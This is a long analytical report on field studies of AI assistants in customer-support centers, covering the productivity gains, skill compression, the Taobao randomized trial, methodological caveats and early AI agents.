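The most obvious weakness of the design is that managers decided who got the assistant. Lasting differences between workers do not bias the estimates, because α_i absorbs them, but managers may have picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each worker's start date with the date on which the first person in the same team got access. That date depended more on training schedules and time zones than on any one worker's prospects.

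With this method, the estimated effects on handle time and chats per hour were almost the same as before. But the estimated gain in resolutions per hour rose from 0.30 to 0.55, because the estimated increase in the share of chats resolved rose from 1.3 to 7.4 percentage points. This suggests that managers' choices did not inflate the result. It also shows that the evidence on speed is much firmer than the evidence on quality.

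For the pilot, the company chose about 50 workers at random and gave about half of them the assistant for seven weeks. The economists could not find out who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 workers who had the assistant with everyone who did not yet have it, which lost most of the benefit of random assignment. Those 22 gained 0.20 resolutions per hour, and their handle time fell by 3.7 minutes, the same as in the main study.

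The table compares these results with the main estimate and with estimates from four newer methods for staggered rollouts, which are named after the economists who developed them. Percentages are shares of the average before access, and the last column gives the range in which the true effect probably lies.

| Method | Gain in resolutions per hour | Gain in percent | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
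| Main estimate | 0.30 | 15% | 0.24–0.37 |
| 22 pilot workers against all workers without access | 0.20 | 10% | 0.04–0.37 |
| Start date of the worker's team | 0.55 | 28% | 0.37–0.73 |
| de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 11% | 0.14–0.30 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 25% | 0.37–0.61 |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 26% | 0.34–0.71 |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 29% | 0.44–0.71 |

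Every method shows a gain, so the assistant almost certainly helped. The economists call the results similar, but a range of 10% to 29% is wide. A center with 200 workers and a fixed number of contacts would need 18 fewer workers with a 10% gain and 45 fewer with a 29% gain. Three of the four newer methods give a higher estimate than the main one, as one would expect if the early adopters were still improving.

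The main estimate gives every worker equal weight in each month, whether they handled 20 chats or 200. When the economists weighted workers by the number of chats they handled, however, the estimated gain fell to 0.25 resolutions per hour. Because busy workers also start from a higher level, this is about 10% of the weighted average, compared with 14% for the main estimate on the same basis. The busiest workers evidently gained less, so an employer that wants to know how many hours it will save should use the weighted figure.

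Data on quality are incomplete too. The outsourcers did not consistently record whether chats ended in a solution, so resolutions per hour, the measure behind the 15% figure, could be calculated for only 2,163 of the 5,172 workers. Handle time and chats per hour, which are available for 3,633 workers, also improved. But if the outsourcers that kept good records were also better managed, the workers behind the 15% figure may not be typical.

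All of these workers also served one company, with one tool and a fairly stable product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the result to all occupations and AI systems. They suggest that where products change quickly, an assistant could be more useful because it gathers new solutions, or less useful because it repeats old ones. GPT-3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the study follows workers for only about five months after they got access.

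The vendor supplied its client's data, and SIEPR notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a startup in 2021 that helps companies apply generative AI. These interests make replication by other researchers more valuable, though they do not undermine the calculations. Ni and colleagues later tested an assistant at Alibaba with thousands of workers and an identifiable control group.

### Wages, hiring and total employment

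The records do not include pay. Managers thought some workers had earned larger bonuses, since bonus targets depended on handle time and resolution rates. They also warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. If that happened here, workers would solve more problems for the same money, and the study could not detect it.

The study also cannot show whether the company hired fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. That matches the 14% productivity gain in the draft, while a 15% gain would save 13% of hours and the gain weighted by chats would save about 9%. These savings assume that customers ask for no more help than before, and the economists point out that better service could raise demand.

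"Generative AI at Work" also leaves the long-run effects open. A company whose beginners become productive sooner might hire more of them, or use the same chats to develop software that needs no support worker. One manager said that some contact centers were already paying skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

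## Why newer and weaker workers gained most

The 15% average gain was unevenly spread. Support workers who were new to the job or had been performing poorly solved roughly 30% more problems per hour with the assistant, while the best and longest-serving workers solved hardly any more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed the best workers' habits on to everyone else. They tested this idea in several ways, and the evidence is strong on some points and weak on others.

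### Gains by skill and experience

To measure skill, the economists ranked workers each month against others at the same employer on handle time, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. They averaged the three ranks, averaged the results over three months, and divided the workers into fifths. A worker in the top fifth performed well by the standards of one employer but might have ranked in the middle at a stronger outsourcer.

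The estimates come from the regression in the previous section, with the single effect β replaced by five:

y_it = δ_t + α_i + Σ_q β_q·(AI_it × Q_iq) + γ·X_it + ε_it

Q_iq is 1 if worker i was in skill quintile q when they got access to the assistant and 0 otherwise, so β_q is the assistant's effect on workers in that quintile. A second regression estimates the effect for each of five experience bands. New workers tend to be weaker, so the economists held experience constant when comparing skill groups and skill constant when comparing experience groups.

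| Worker's position on getting access | Gain in resolutions per hour | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by skill | 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.62 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.14 |
| Less than 1 month in the job | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 1–2 months | 0.39 | 0.31 to 0.47 |
| 3–6 months | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.49 |
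| 7–12 months | 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| More than 12 months | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

Output rose 36% among the lowest fifth of workers. In the 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled workers.

The three middle fifths of workers by skill all gained about 0.3 resolutions per hour, and workers with 7 to 12 months' experience gained nearly as much as those with one or two. Only the top fifth and those with more than a year in the job had no measurable gain. The company regarded anyone with more than six months' experience as "very experienced", so the assistant helped many people whom their managers no longer saw as learners.

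Quality fell slightly among the top fifth of workers, who solved a smaller share of their chats and had less satisfied customers. Both declines were statistically significant. These workers' handle time did not change, and they took on a few more chats per hour. Workers with more than a year's experience showed much the same pattern. For the top fifth, the extra chats roughly offset the lower share solved, so resolutions per hour changed little.

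This narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers is called skill compression. Suppose one worker solves 1.5 problems an hour and another solves 2.5, or 1.67 times as many. If the assistant raises the weaker worker's output by 30% and does nothing for the stronger one, the weaker worker solves 1.95 and the ratio falls to 1.28. Without the assistant, a company that needed to solve 100 problems an hour could employ 40 of the stronger workers or 67 of the weaker ones. With it, about 51 of the weaker ones would be enough, so the company has less reason to pay extra for the stronger ones.

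*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) formally proves that AI can narrow the gap in output between stronger and weaker workers. It defines compression as the gap before the tool minus the gap afterwards, which in this example is 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45. In the proof, two workers are equally good at one part of a job, and better at it than the AI, but one is weaker at another part. If the AI is better than the weaker worker at that other part by a wide enough margin, the gap can shrink a great deal. The result depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker, so a much better model than GPT-3 might also have helped the top fifth.

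### Two months with the assistant, six without

The economists also followed workers from their first month in the job, when all of them began at about 1.8 resolutions per hour. Workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 after two months and were above 3 after five, while those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5. On most measures, workers with the assistant and two months' experience did at least as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

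A third group worked without the assistant for four months and got it in the fifth. These workers improved at the ordinary pace until then and much faster afterwards, which makes it less likely that the gains came from the company hiring better people when it introduced the assistant.

These curves are less reliable than the main estimate. They follow only people who stayed, and in a job with such high turnover the average can rise because the weakest workers leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the usual term "learning curve" because a worker may speed up by learning the job or by copying good suggestions. The difference affects output only when the software fails or the worker moves to a company that doesn't have it.

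### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is what people can write down for others to follow, such as the steps for resetting a password. Tacit knowledge is what people can use but can't fully explain, such as how to tell that a customer has misdescribed the problem. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) connects these two kinds of knowledge to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing-that" and "knowing-how".

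Managers have long tried to turn the second kind into the first. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Sarah O'Connor describes how the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks into American factories in the early 20th century to record what workers knew. Contact center scripts similarly record what customer service workers know, but only the part someone has managed to write down.

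A language model learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. If someone asks one for an email refusing an employee a raise, it will probably write something polite and conciliatory, although no programmer has defined "conciliatory". Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that because the vendor's training favored the top performers' chats, the assistant could pick up habits that those workers could not have explained and suggest them to a beginner during a chat. The best workers would gain little, because the suggestions were versions of what they already did.

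### How closely workers followed the suggestions

If the suggestions caused the gains, workers who used more of them should have gained more. The economists divided workers into fifths by the share of suggestions they followed in their first month with access. The fifth that followed the smallest share gained 0.21 resolutions per hour, about 11% of the average before access, and the fifth that followed the largest share gained 0.43, about 22%.

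Workers chose how much to rely on the assistant, though, so those who used it most may have been the ones with the most to gain. Their later behavior offers a partial check, because workers who were skeptical at first would have had no reason to follow more suggestions if the suggestions were useless to them. The third of workers who began by following fewer than 20% of suggestions had raised that share by more than half five months later. Workers with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first, compared with 37% for those with under three months, and caught up over the same period.

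Weaker and stronger workers followed suggestions at similar rates throughout, so the weaker ones' larger gains came from getting more out of each suggestion, not from using the assistant more. One would expect this if the suggestions contained something the weaker workers did not know.

### When the assistant stopped working

The vendor's system occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours. On September 10, 2020, an engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose to almost 100%. These outages help show whether workers had learned from the suggestions or only copied them, because only those who had learned something should stay faster without them.

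When the assistant was working, chats were about four minutes shorter than the 42-minute average before access. During outages soon after workers got access, they were not reliably faster than before. In later outages, they saved up to nine minutes per chat. The saving was concentrated among workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that workers learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

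The estimates are too erratic to support much confidence that workers learned from the assistant. In the last period they cover, the time saved during outages falls to two minutes and is indistinguishable from zero. For workers who had followed few suggestions, the estimates range from nine minutes slower to nine minutes faster. Workers who went on to follow many suggestions were already getting faster before they had the assistant. Their chats were two to four minutes longer several periods before access than just before it, so part of the later time saved may be a continuation of that improvement. Outages were also rare, and the data for individual chats show how long each took but not whether the worker solved the problem. Some learning is plausible, but the economists state it more firmly than these figures justify.

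### Common and rare problems

The assistant should help most on topics that the worker knows little about and the model covers well. To test this, the economists used Gemini, Google's language model, to sort the chats by topic.

The assistant cut the length of chats by about 10% on the most common topics: payroll, taxes and account access. It cut them by 14% on moderately rare topics, those between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity, and by 11% on the rarest tenth. Even a new worker probably knows how to handle a common problem such as resetting a password, while the model had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from.

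The pattern is clearer when topics are ranked by each worker's own experience with them. Among topics that were equally common across the company, the assistant shortened chats by 10% on those a worker had handled most often and by 14% on those the worker had handled least.

The differences are in the direction the economists' explanation predicts, but they are small. Unfamiliar topics cannot account for most of the gap between beginners and veterans, because the assistant saved nearly as much time on familiar ones. The sorting of chats by topic was also imprecise. All three human reviewers agreed on the topic of only 30% of the chats in a test sample, and Gemini matched them on 87% of those. Misplaced chats would make the groups look more alike than they were, so the true differences may be larger.

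### How workers wrote

Gemini also scored the workers' messages from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to understand and how much they read like a native speaker of American English had written them. A sign-off such as "have a blessed day", which is correct but uncommon in the United States, would lower the second score. Most workers already averaged more than 4.2 on both scales.

With the assistant, both scores rose by about a quarter of a point, a large change given that the middle half of workers spanned only 0.4 points. On the native-speaker scale, workers in the Philippines gained 0.25 points and those in the United States gained 0.16. Since Americans gained too, the scores must also reflect polish. The scores are based on the messages customers received, some of which the software drafted, so the gains show better service but don't show that workers' English improved.

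The economists then directly compared the messages of the best and worst fifths of workers. They used a model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then scored how alike two lists were from 0 to 1. For example, "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68. Before the assistant was introduced, a worker's chats in one month typically scored 0.67 against the same worker's chats in another month, which is a practical upper limit for comparisons between different workers.

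The similarity score between the best and worst workers' messages was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it, which closes half the gap to 0.67. The weaker workers' writing also changed more than the stronger workers', which suggests that they moved toward the best workers' style. But people who paste suggestions from the same software will sound more alike regardless of what they have learned, and a change in customers' questions could also have affected the scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

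### Luck, ceilings and bonuses

Regression to the mean can also look like skill compression. The economists ranked workers by three months of results, and some of those at the bottom had been unlucky with their customers. Their results would tend to improve with or without the assistant, while the results of lucky workers at the top would tend to fall.

To check for regression to the mean, the economists plotted the output of the top, middle and bottom thirds of workers before and after access. Output kept rising in all three groups, including the top third. But support workers generally improve over time, which could hide a modest fall caused by luck. The results by experience are better evidence, because months in the job don't depend on luck. Among workers of similar skill, the newest gained far more than the most experienced. Regression to the mean can't explain that difference, though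 it may exaggerate the gap in gains between the top and bottom fifths.

The best workers may also have gained less in quality partly because they had little room to improve, since nobody can solve more than 100% of chats. But resolutions per hour has no such limit, and reaching the limit on quality would not make a worker get worse.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) leaves open why the best workers' performance declined. They may have relied on suggestions that were worse than their own answers, or failed to adapt the suggestions to what they knew. Ni and colleagues also found signs that an assistant disrupted the work of Taobao's top performers. AI does not always narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. The review describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales workers in which an AI chatbot helped the skilled ones more.

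Bonuses are harder to rule out, because they depended on hitting targets. A worker already above the target earns nothing extra by going faster, so a top performer might have used the assistant to make the job easier, while someone just below the target had a strong incentive to use it to speed up. The study has no pay records, so its data can't be used to test this. Bonuses could explain why the best workers' output stayed flat, and even why their quality slipped, if they were far enough above the target that a small drop wouldn't reduce their bonus. They do not explain why the assistant helped more on unfamiliar topics. The most likely explanation is that the assistant gave weaker workers answers they lacked and that incentives affected how the best workers used it.

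### The best workers and the training data

The same process creates a problem for the company because top performers supplied many of the examples used to train the model, but their colleagues got the benefit.

Skilled workers came to follow suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though the quality of their work dipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that a skilled worker will see little point in writing an excellent answer when an adequate one is already on the screen. The vendor retrained the model on new chats, so if skilled workers wrote fewer answers of their own, the model would learn more from its own suggestions and less from original solutions. A new software fault would be the hardest case, because someone has to solve it before the model has any example to copy. Newer versions of the assistant worked about as well as older ones, but the data cover less than a year of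 the rollout, probably too little time for the problem to appear.

The economists suggest paying people for the training data they produce. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a customer support example in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* to show why it would be hard to work out how much each person is owed. A worker rejects the AI's reply and grants a customer an approved exception for hardship. The company stores both replies, and reviewers turn the better one into a model answer. Engineers then use the pair to train the next version of the assistant. The company can trace the answer to the worker and delete it while it is stored in a library. Once it has been used in training, nobody can reliably separate it from thousands of other people's contributions to the model. A company that wants to reward such answers would therefore have to record who wrote them when they are written.

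Workers may also respond by sharing less of their work. Danielle Li, one of the economists who studied the 2020–2021 rollout, and two colleagues later ran a large online survey experiment with full-time American workers (Cullen, Li and Li 2025, *Labor as Capital*). Those who learned that records of their work could train AI to replicate their expertise chose to share less of it, because they feared for their careers. In Song and colleagues' experiment, 61 professionals completed a simulated task and then decided whether their organization could reuse what they had produced. They were less willing to allow this if an AI system, rather than another person, would use the work.

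Neither experiment was about support workers, who have less choice about sharing their chats because the company records them. They can still put less thought into a chat.

The workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed preferred to own their data individually. In the economists' theoretical model, individual ownership stops workers from hiding what they know but can leave all of them worse off. If one skilled support worker sells a set of chats, the company can train an assistant on them and needs the other workers less, so they must accept worse terms. Cullen and colleagues find that collective ownership gives the best result, because workers share what they know and bargain together over the gains.

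Companies have only begun to test milder incentives. In a trial that Cullen registered as *Creating AI Coworkers*, a large consulting firm is letting employees train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the employees, chosen at random, receive recognition and promotion opportunities for the agents they create. The trial runs from July 2026 to July 2027.

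## Assistants tested again, 2021–2024

The 15% gain in resolutions per hour came from one company, where managers chose who got the assistant first. Two later experiments assigned the assistant at random, one at an American meal delivery company in 2021 and the other on Taobao in early 2024. In both, workers replied faster and customers reacted more warmly, and newer or weaker workers seemed to gain most. In the Taobao experiment, the assistant made no difference to whether customers came back with the same problem.

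### A random order of access

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School studied a company that sells prepared meals by weekly subscription. Its customers contact support about late or missing boxes, refunds and cancellations. The experiment covered 138 support workers and more than 250,000 chats over a year, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of their paper *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*.

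The assistant came from L.ai, a company that grew out of Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that offers mental health support by text message. L.ai trained the software on more than 3 million customer service conversations. It showed the worker a suggested reply or advice on how to respond. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, describe suggestions with four steps: an offer to help, an apology, an acknowledgment of the customer's feelings, and thanks. The company did not tell customers that software was involved.

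Every chat worker eventually got the assistant, and the researchers randomized when each one did. The first workers got it on January 18, 2021, and the last on September 29. Few could have changed their behavior in anticipation, because they worked remotely and the company told each of them privately, one day ahead.

*Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports a test of whether workers' experience, workload or speed predicted when they got access, and none did. People who worked only in chat got access about a month earlier than those who also answered phones or email, but chance could have produced that gap. With 138 workers, the test would have detected only large differences.

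Workers with the assistant took 22% less time to reply to each message. Two methods designed for staggered rollouts estimated reductions of 16% and 33%, so the assistant clearly sped up replies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect appeared immediately and stayed about the same, whereas the gain at the software company took three months to level out. L.ai did not update its model during the experiment, and Zhang and Narayandas think the tool was simple enough that workers had little to learn.

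Reply time is a narrower measure than handle time. Workers with the assistant also sent more messages, so a chat with quicker replies could still last as long as before, and a manager cannot convert the 22% drop in reply time into chats per hour.

### Who gained at the meal company

New workers gained more than experienced ones. The Harvard summary gives an estimated 70.3% cut in reply time for a "brand new" worker and equates access to the assistant with nearly five months of experience. But the 70.3% is for a hypothetical worker, calculated by extending a fitted curve down to zero experience. The half of workers with less than the median 190 days in the job became about 36% faster, and the more experienced half about 28% faster. Those figures come from a different method from the one behind the 22%, but they suggest that the gain shrinks much more gradually with experience.

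Zhang and Narayandas measured customers' reactions by scoring the tone of the last message in each chat, adjusting for the tone of the first. The assistant raised the closing tone by 0.45 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The two alternative methods gave 0.28 and 0.42. These scores reflect how customers end a chat. Most closing messages thank the worker, report that everything is fine, or decline further help, and a customer can do any of these with the problem still unsolved.

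The researchers used Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to classify the workers' messages as showing empathy, giving information or offering a solution. All three kinds became more common with the assistant, and empathy rose most. Part of the increase reflects longer exchanges, because the researchers counted messages. The three counts accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in tone. Comparable increases in each kind were associated with gains in closing tone of 0.38 for empathy, 0.27 for information and 0.08 for solutions. These are correlations, but they suggest that the closing tone depended far more on how workers wrote than on the solutions they offered.

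The reason for the chat also mattered. When customers wanted to cancel, the assistant helped workers find out why and offer an alternative. For one customer who was leaving because of dietary restrictions, it suggested a plan with low-fat meals. When customers complained repeatedly about the same thing, replies sped up the most but tone improved the least, by about 0.26 compared with 0.41 for cancellations. The sample was too small to be sure of that gap, but it is plausible because better replies may not fix the underlying problem. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because the company had opened a new fulfillment center. The assistant helped the worker identify the cause, and the worker offered credits, which the customer called "not a solution".

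### When fast replies backfired

The company's customers often met a chatbot before they reached a person. If the chatbot had failed to understand them and the worker then replied very quickly, some customers suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and their tone worsened. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that slower replies helped to restore trust in these chats. Workers also copied suggestions slightly less often after a chatbot failure, by about 1.8 percentage points. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether the workers had lost faith in the software or were trying to sound human.

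The assistant also affected workers' mood, which they rated each day on a seven-point scale. People who worked only in chat felt better once they had it. People who also answered phones and email felt worse on days without it, and they pulled the overall average down. Zhang and Narayandas think the assistant changed what these workers expected of the job. Workers with the assistant were less likely to report either a bad day or a very happy one. In interviews, they described solving a customer's problem as rewarding, and clicking on a suggestion may be less so. The main regression compares different people as well as the same people over time, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on speed. It is still a reason for caution about the drop in turnover at the software company, where everyone worked in chat.

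### The Taobao trial

Ni and colleagues' experiment had more than 40 times as many workers and kept its comparison group intact to the end. About half of the 5,940 workers got the assistant on January 23, 2024. The rest worked without it until the trial ended on February 19, and the company gave it to everyone the next day. The records, which also cover the four weeks before the trial, include 2.56 million chats and about 389,000 customer ratings. All the workers had been in the job for less than a year, four months on average, so the trial cannot show how veterans respond.

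These workers handled problems after a purchase. About 77% of the chats were about refunds, and most of the rest were about shipping fees. The assistant, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen language models, offered its diagnosis and solution as two lines of text near the start of a chat. For example, it might note that an exchange was in progress and propose speeding it up.

Among workers with access to the assistant, 17.9% never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat. Workers sent most of the suggestions they used without editing them. In an anonymous company survey five months later, two thirds of the 834 respondents said they tended to follow the assistant at busy times, and 9% said they did when work was light. In the trial's logs, however, workers used it less when they had more chats open, which suggests the opposite.

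### The effect of access and the effect of use

Random assignment makes it easy to measure the effect of access, or the intention-to-treat effect, by comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not. The effect of using a suggestion is harder to measure because workers decide when to use one. On Taobao, workers with low ratings used the assistant more, so simply comparing users with nonusers would make it look worse than it is.

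Ni and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of use from the effect of access. On an average day, a worker with access used the assistant in 28.7% of chats, and access cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9%. A 27.6% cut from use would produce that effect, since 28.7% × 27.6% = 7.9%. The exact calculation uses logarithms. Access raised usage by 25.4 percentage points after adjustments and lowered the logarithm of identification time by 0.082. Dividing 0.082 by 0.254 gives 0.323, and a fall of 0.323 in the logarithm is a cut of 27.6%.

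This method assumes that access helps only when a worker sends a suggestion. Ni and colleagues checked the workers who never used one and found no change in their results. But a worker could benefit from reading the diagnosis and still type a reply from scratch, which the logs record as no use. If that happened often, the estimates overstate the effect of each recorded use. The effect of access does not depend on this assumption, so it is the safer number for planning.

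| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

Access to the assistant saved about 3 seconds in identifying the problem and about 5 seconds over the whole chat. Customers were slightly happier, and about 12 fewer of every 1,000 who left a rating gave a one or a two.

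The assistant had no detectable effect on repeat contacts, though the trial was large enough to detect a change of about half a percentage point in either direction. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules, which fix the remedies a worker may offer. The assistant could help a worker reach the permitted remedy sooner and explain it better, but it did not add new remedies, so a customer who was not entitled to a refund still did not get one.

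When workers used the assistant, they also replied faster in the closing stage, where it made no suggestions. Customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often answered with a brief "okay" or "thanks". Ni and colleagues interpret this as the worker taking the lead. It may also mean that customers had less chance to explain a problem that the software had misread. The assistant had no effect on repeat contacts, which suggests that this did not happen often enough to do harm on average.

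### Results by performance fifth

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. The table gives the effect of access on each fifth. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| Fifth by earlier rating | Share of chats with a suggestion used | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Rating | Repeat contact within three days |
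|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 | 0.0 points* |
| Second | 25.3% | −10.4% | −1.6%* | +0.19 | −0.1 points* |
| Middle | 21.9% | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −0.2 points* |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −7.1% | +0.3%* | −0.02* | −0.3 points* |
| Highest | 18.3% | −3.9% | +1.3%* | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

Everyone identified problems faster, but the weakest workers shortened their chats most and had by far the largest gain in ratings. Ratings for the top fifth of workers fell, their share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points, and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

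The pattern resembles the one at the software company, but the size of the effects in the ratings column is hard to believe. Converted into effects of using the assistant, they imply that a worker in the lowest fifth who used it in every chat would gain 2.14 points. That would raise the group's average from 2.18 to 4.32, above the 4.01 that the best workers earned before the trial. A top worker who used it in every chat would lose 1.51 points and fall to about 2.5. Two lines of suggested text are unlikely to change ratings that much in either direction.

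Regression to the mean probably explains part of the estimated gain for the lowest-rated fifth of workers, since some of them had been unlucky with their customers and would have recovered anyway. Workers averaged about 37 ratings each before the trial, and individual ratings varied so much that luck alone would typically move a worker's average by about 0.3 points. Among workers with the assistant, the lowest fifth's average rose by 0.80 points from one period to the next. The estimated effect of the assistant is 0.81 points, about the same as the entire rise, even though some of that rise was probably recovery from bad luck.

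The published regression doesn't seem to remove the effect of luck. It adjusts for changes over time that were common to all workers, but not for changes within each fifth. Comparing assisted and unassisted workers from the same fifth would remove that effect, since luck would affect both groups equally. Ni and colleagues report ratings by fifth before and during the trial only for workers who had the assistant. They found similar results when they ranked workers by speed, which helps a little, though luck affects that ranking too.

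This makes the trial weaker evidence for skill compression than its table suggests, but it doesn't change the average effects, because random assignment spread luck evenly between the two halves of the trial. The larger gains for newer workers at the software and meal companies are stronger evidence of compression.

### Why the top fifth may have done worse

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way the best workers juggled several chats at once. With the assistant, customers of the top fifth of workers waited about 27% longer while the worker was writing in other chats. For everyone else, this wait fell or did not clearly change. The top fifth's replies also became about 9% slower overall and 19% slower in the closing stage. Ni and colleagues suggest that once the assistant had helped a good worker through the opening, the worker moved on to another customer and was slow to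 come back.

Almost all of the increase in repeat contacts among the top fifth's customers came within ten minutes of the end of the chat. This is consistent with customers feeling that the conversation had stopped too early. Luck in the earlier ratings would not obviously explain that timing.

The 27% increase in time away is only marginally significant: chance would produce one that large in up to a tenth of such tests. It also looks too small to explain the drop in ratings. In chats from before the trial, a 27% increase in time away went with a rating about 0.05 points lower, while the estimated loss from using the assistant was 1.51 points, roughly 28 times as much. Even if the true loss is far smaller, divided attention can hardly explain most of it, unless customers mind waiting much more than the earlier chats suggest.

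The researchers tested several other explanations. The top fifth did not get a different mix of problems, and the assistant's diagnosis matched the category the worker finally recorded about as often for them as for the lowest fifth. They did not rely on the assistant too much, since they used it less than half as often. They took no longer to decide whether to use a suggestion, and they did not have more chats open than similar workers without the assistant. Ni and colleagues say the disruption is consistent with their data but do not claim to have proved it.

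In the later survey, 62% of the highest-ranked workers called the suggestions helpful, compared with 71% of the lowest-ranked. About half of the 35 top-ranked workers who wrote comments complained about accuracy. A manager could reasonably let such workers switch the assistant off, and nothing in the trial indicates that this would slow them down much.

### Why the gains were smaller than in 2020–2021

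The 1.1% cut in chat length on Taobao was much smaller than the 8.5% cut in handle time that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found at the software company. Differences in the work explain much of the gap. Diagnosis took up much of a 40-minute chat at the software company but only about 36 seconds on Taobao, so an assistant that sped up only that step could save very little time there. Much of the rest of a Taobao chat was spent waiting, for example for a seller to answer or another system to approve a refund.

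The software company's assistant could also give beginners answers they had not seen before, whereas Taobao's workers already had a short list of remedies to choose from.

Although chats on Taobao got shorter, workers with the assistant handled no more of them a day than those without it, and in the lowest fifth they handled slightly fewer. The software company's workers raised their output largely by taking on more chats at once, but Taobao's assisted workers had about as many chats open as the others. In a center with 200 workers, chats that are 1.1% shorter would reduce the staff needed by about two at most, while the software company's 15% gain would reduce it by 26.

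The results from these two assistants don't indicate the most that current software could save. Both ran on models much weaker than those of late 2026, and Alibaba limited its assistant to the opening of the chat. A better model confined to the same two lines could still save at most about 36 seconds. The larger savings are in steps the assistant did not handle, such as getting an approval or issuing the refund.

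### What "quality improved" can mean

Quality meant something different in each study. At the software company, it meant the resolution rate and net promoter score, neither of which clearly changed, though customers wrote more warmly. At the meal company, it meant the tone of the customer's last message, which improved. On Taobao, it meant ratings, which rose a little, and repeat contacts, which did not change.

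The assistants made conversations more pleasant, but there is no good evidence that they solved more problems. A more pleasant conversation still has value. A customer who cannot get a refund may prefer to learn this quickly and politely, and a worker who meets fewer angry people may have a better day. But a company that reports higher satisfaction after installing an assistant has not shown that fewer customers are left with a broken product or a missing parcel.

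Repeat contacts are an imperfect test of whether problems were solved, because they miss customers who give up. If an assistant's polite explanations persuaded more customers to give up, repeat contacts would fall even if no more problems were solved. Repeat contacts did not fall on Taobao, so at least the higher ratings there did not come with a misleading drop of this kind.

The difference between perceived and actual resolution also matters for staffing. If 38% of chats lead to another, and each of those is equally likely to lead to a further one, every new problem generates an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 1.61 chats. Reducing the rate to 33% would lower this to 1.49 and cut the workload by about 7%, several times what Taobao's assistant could have saved by shortening chats. That would probably require changing what the company allows its workers or software to do for customers. Tuck School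 of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* reports that Taobao later tested an AI agent that could carry out some of the steps itself, which also made service faster but not better.

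## AI agents that answer customers themselves, 2024–2026

Taobao's assistant drafted two lines near the start of a chat, and a support worker wrote the rest. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao that handled the whole conversation, with a worker ready to take over. Its chats were shorter, but customers rated them lower, and those who had become angry with the software stayed dissatisfied after a person stepped in. AI agents do better in 2026, partly because the models have improved and partly because companies have changed what the software may do and when it transfers a chat to a person.

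### How an AI agent handles a contact

Automated customer service begins with sorting customers' problems. On Taobao, software separated standardized problems, which the AI agent could handle, from the rest, which went straight to workers. Sorting is harder when customers don't know what kind of problem they have. The British bank NatWest has to route reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments to the right specialist teams. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that asks the customer questions until it can label the case or declare it inconclusive. In about 3,000 test cases using simulated customers based on old call transcripts, the best version sorted cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu system. When the bank's specialists tried it, the gain was 16%, so the simulated customers may have been easier to understand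 than real people.

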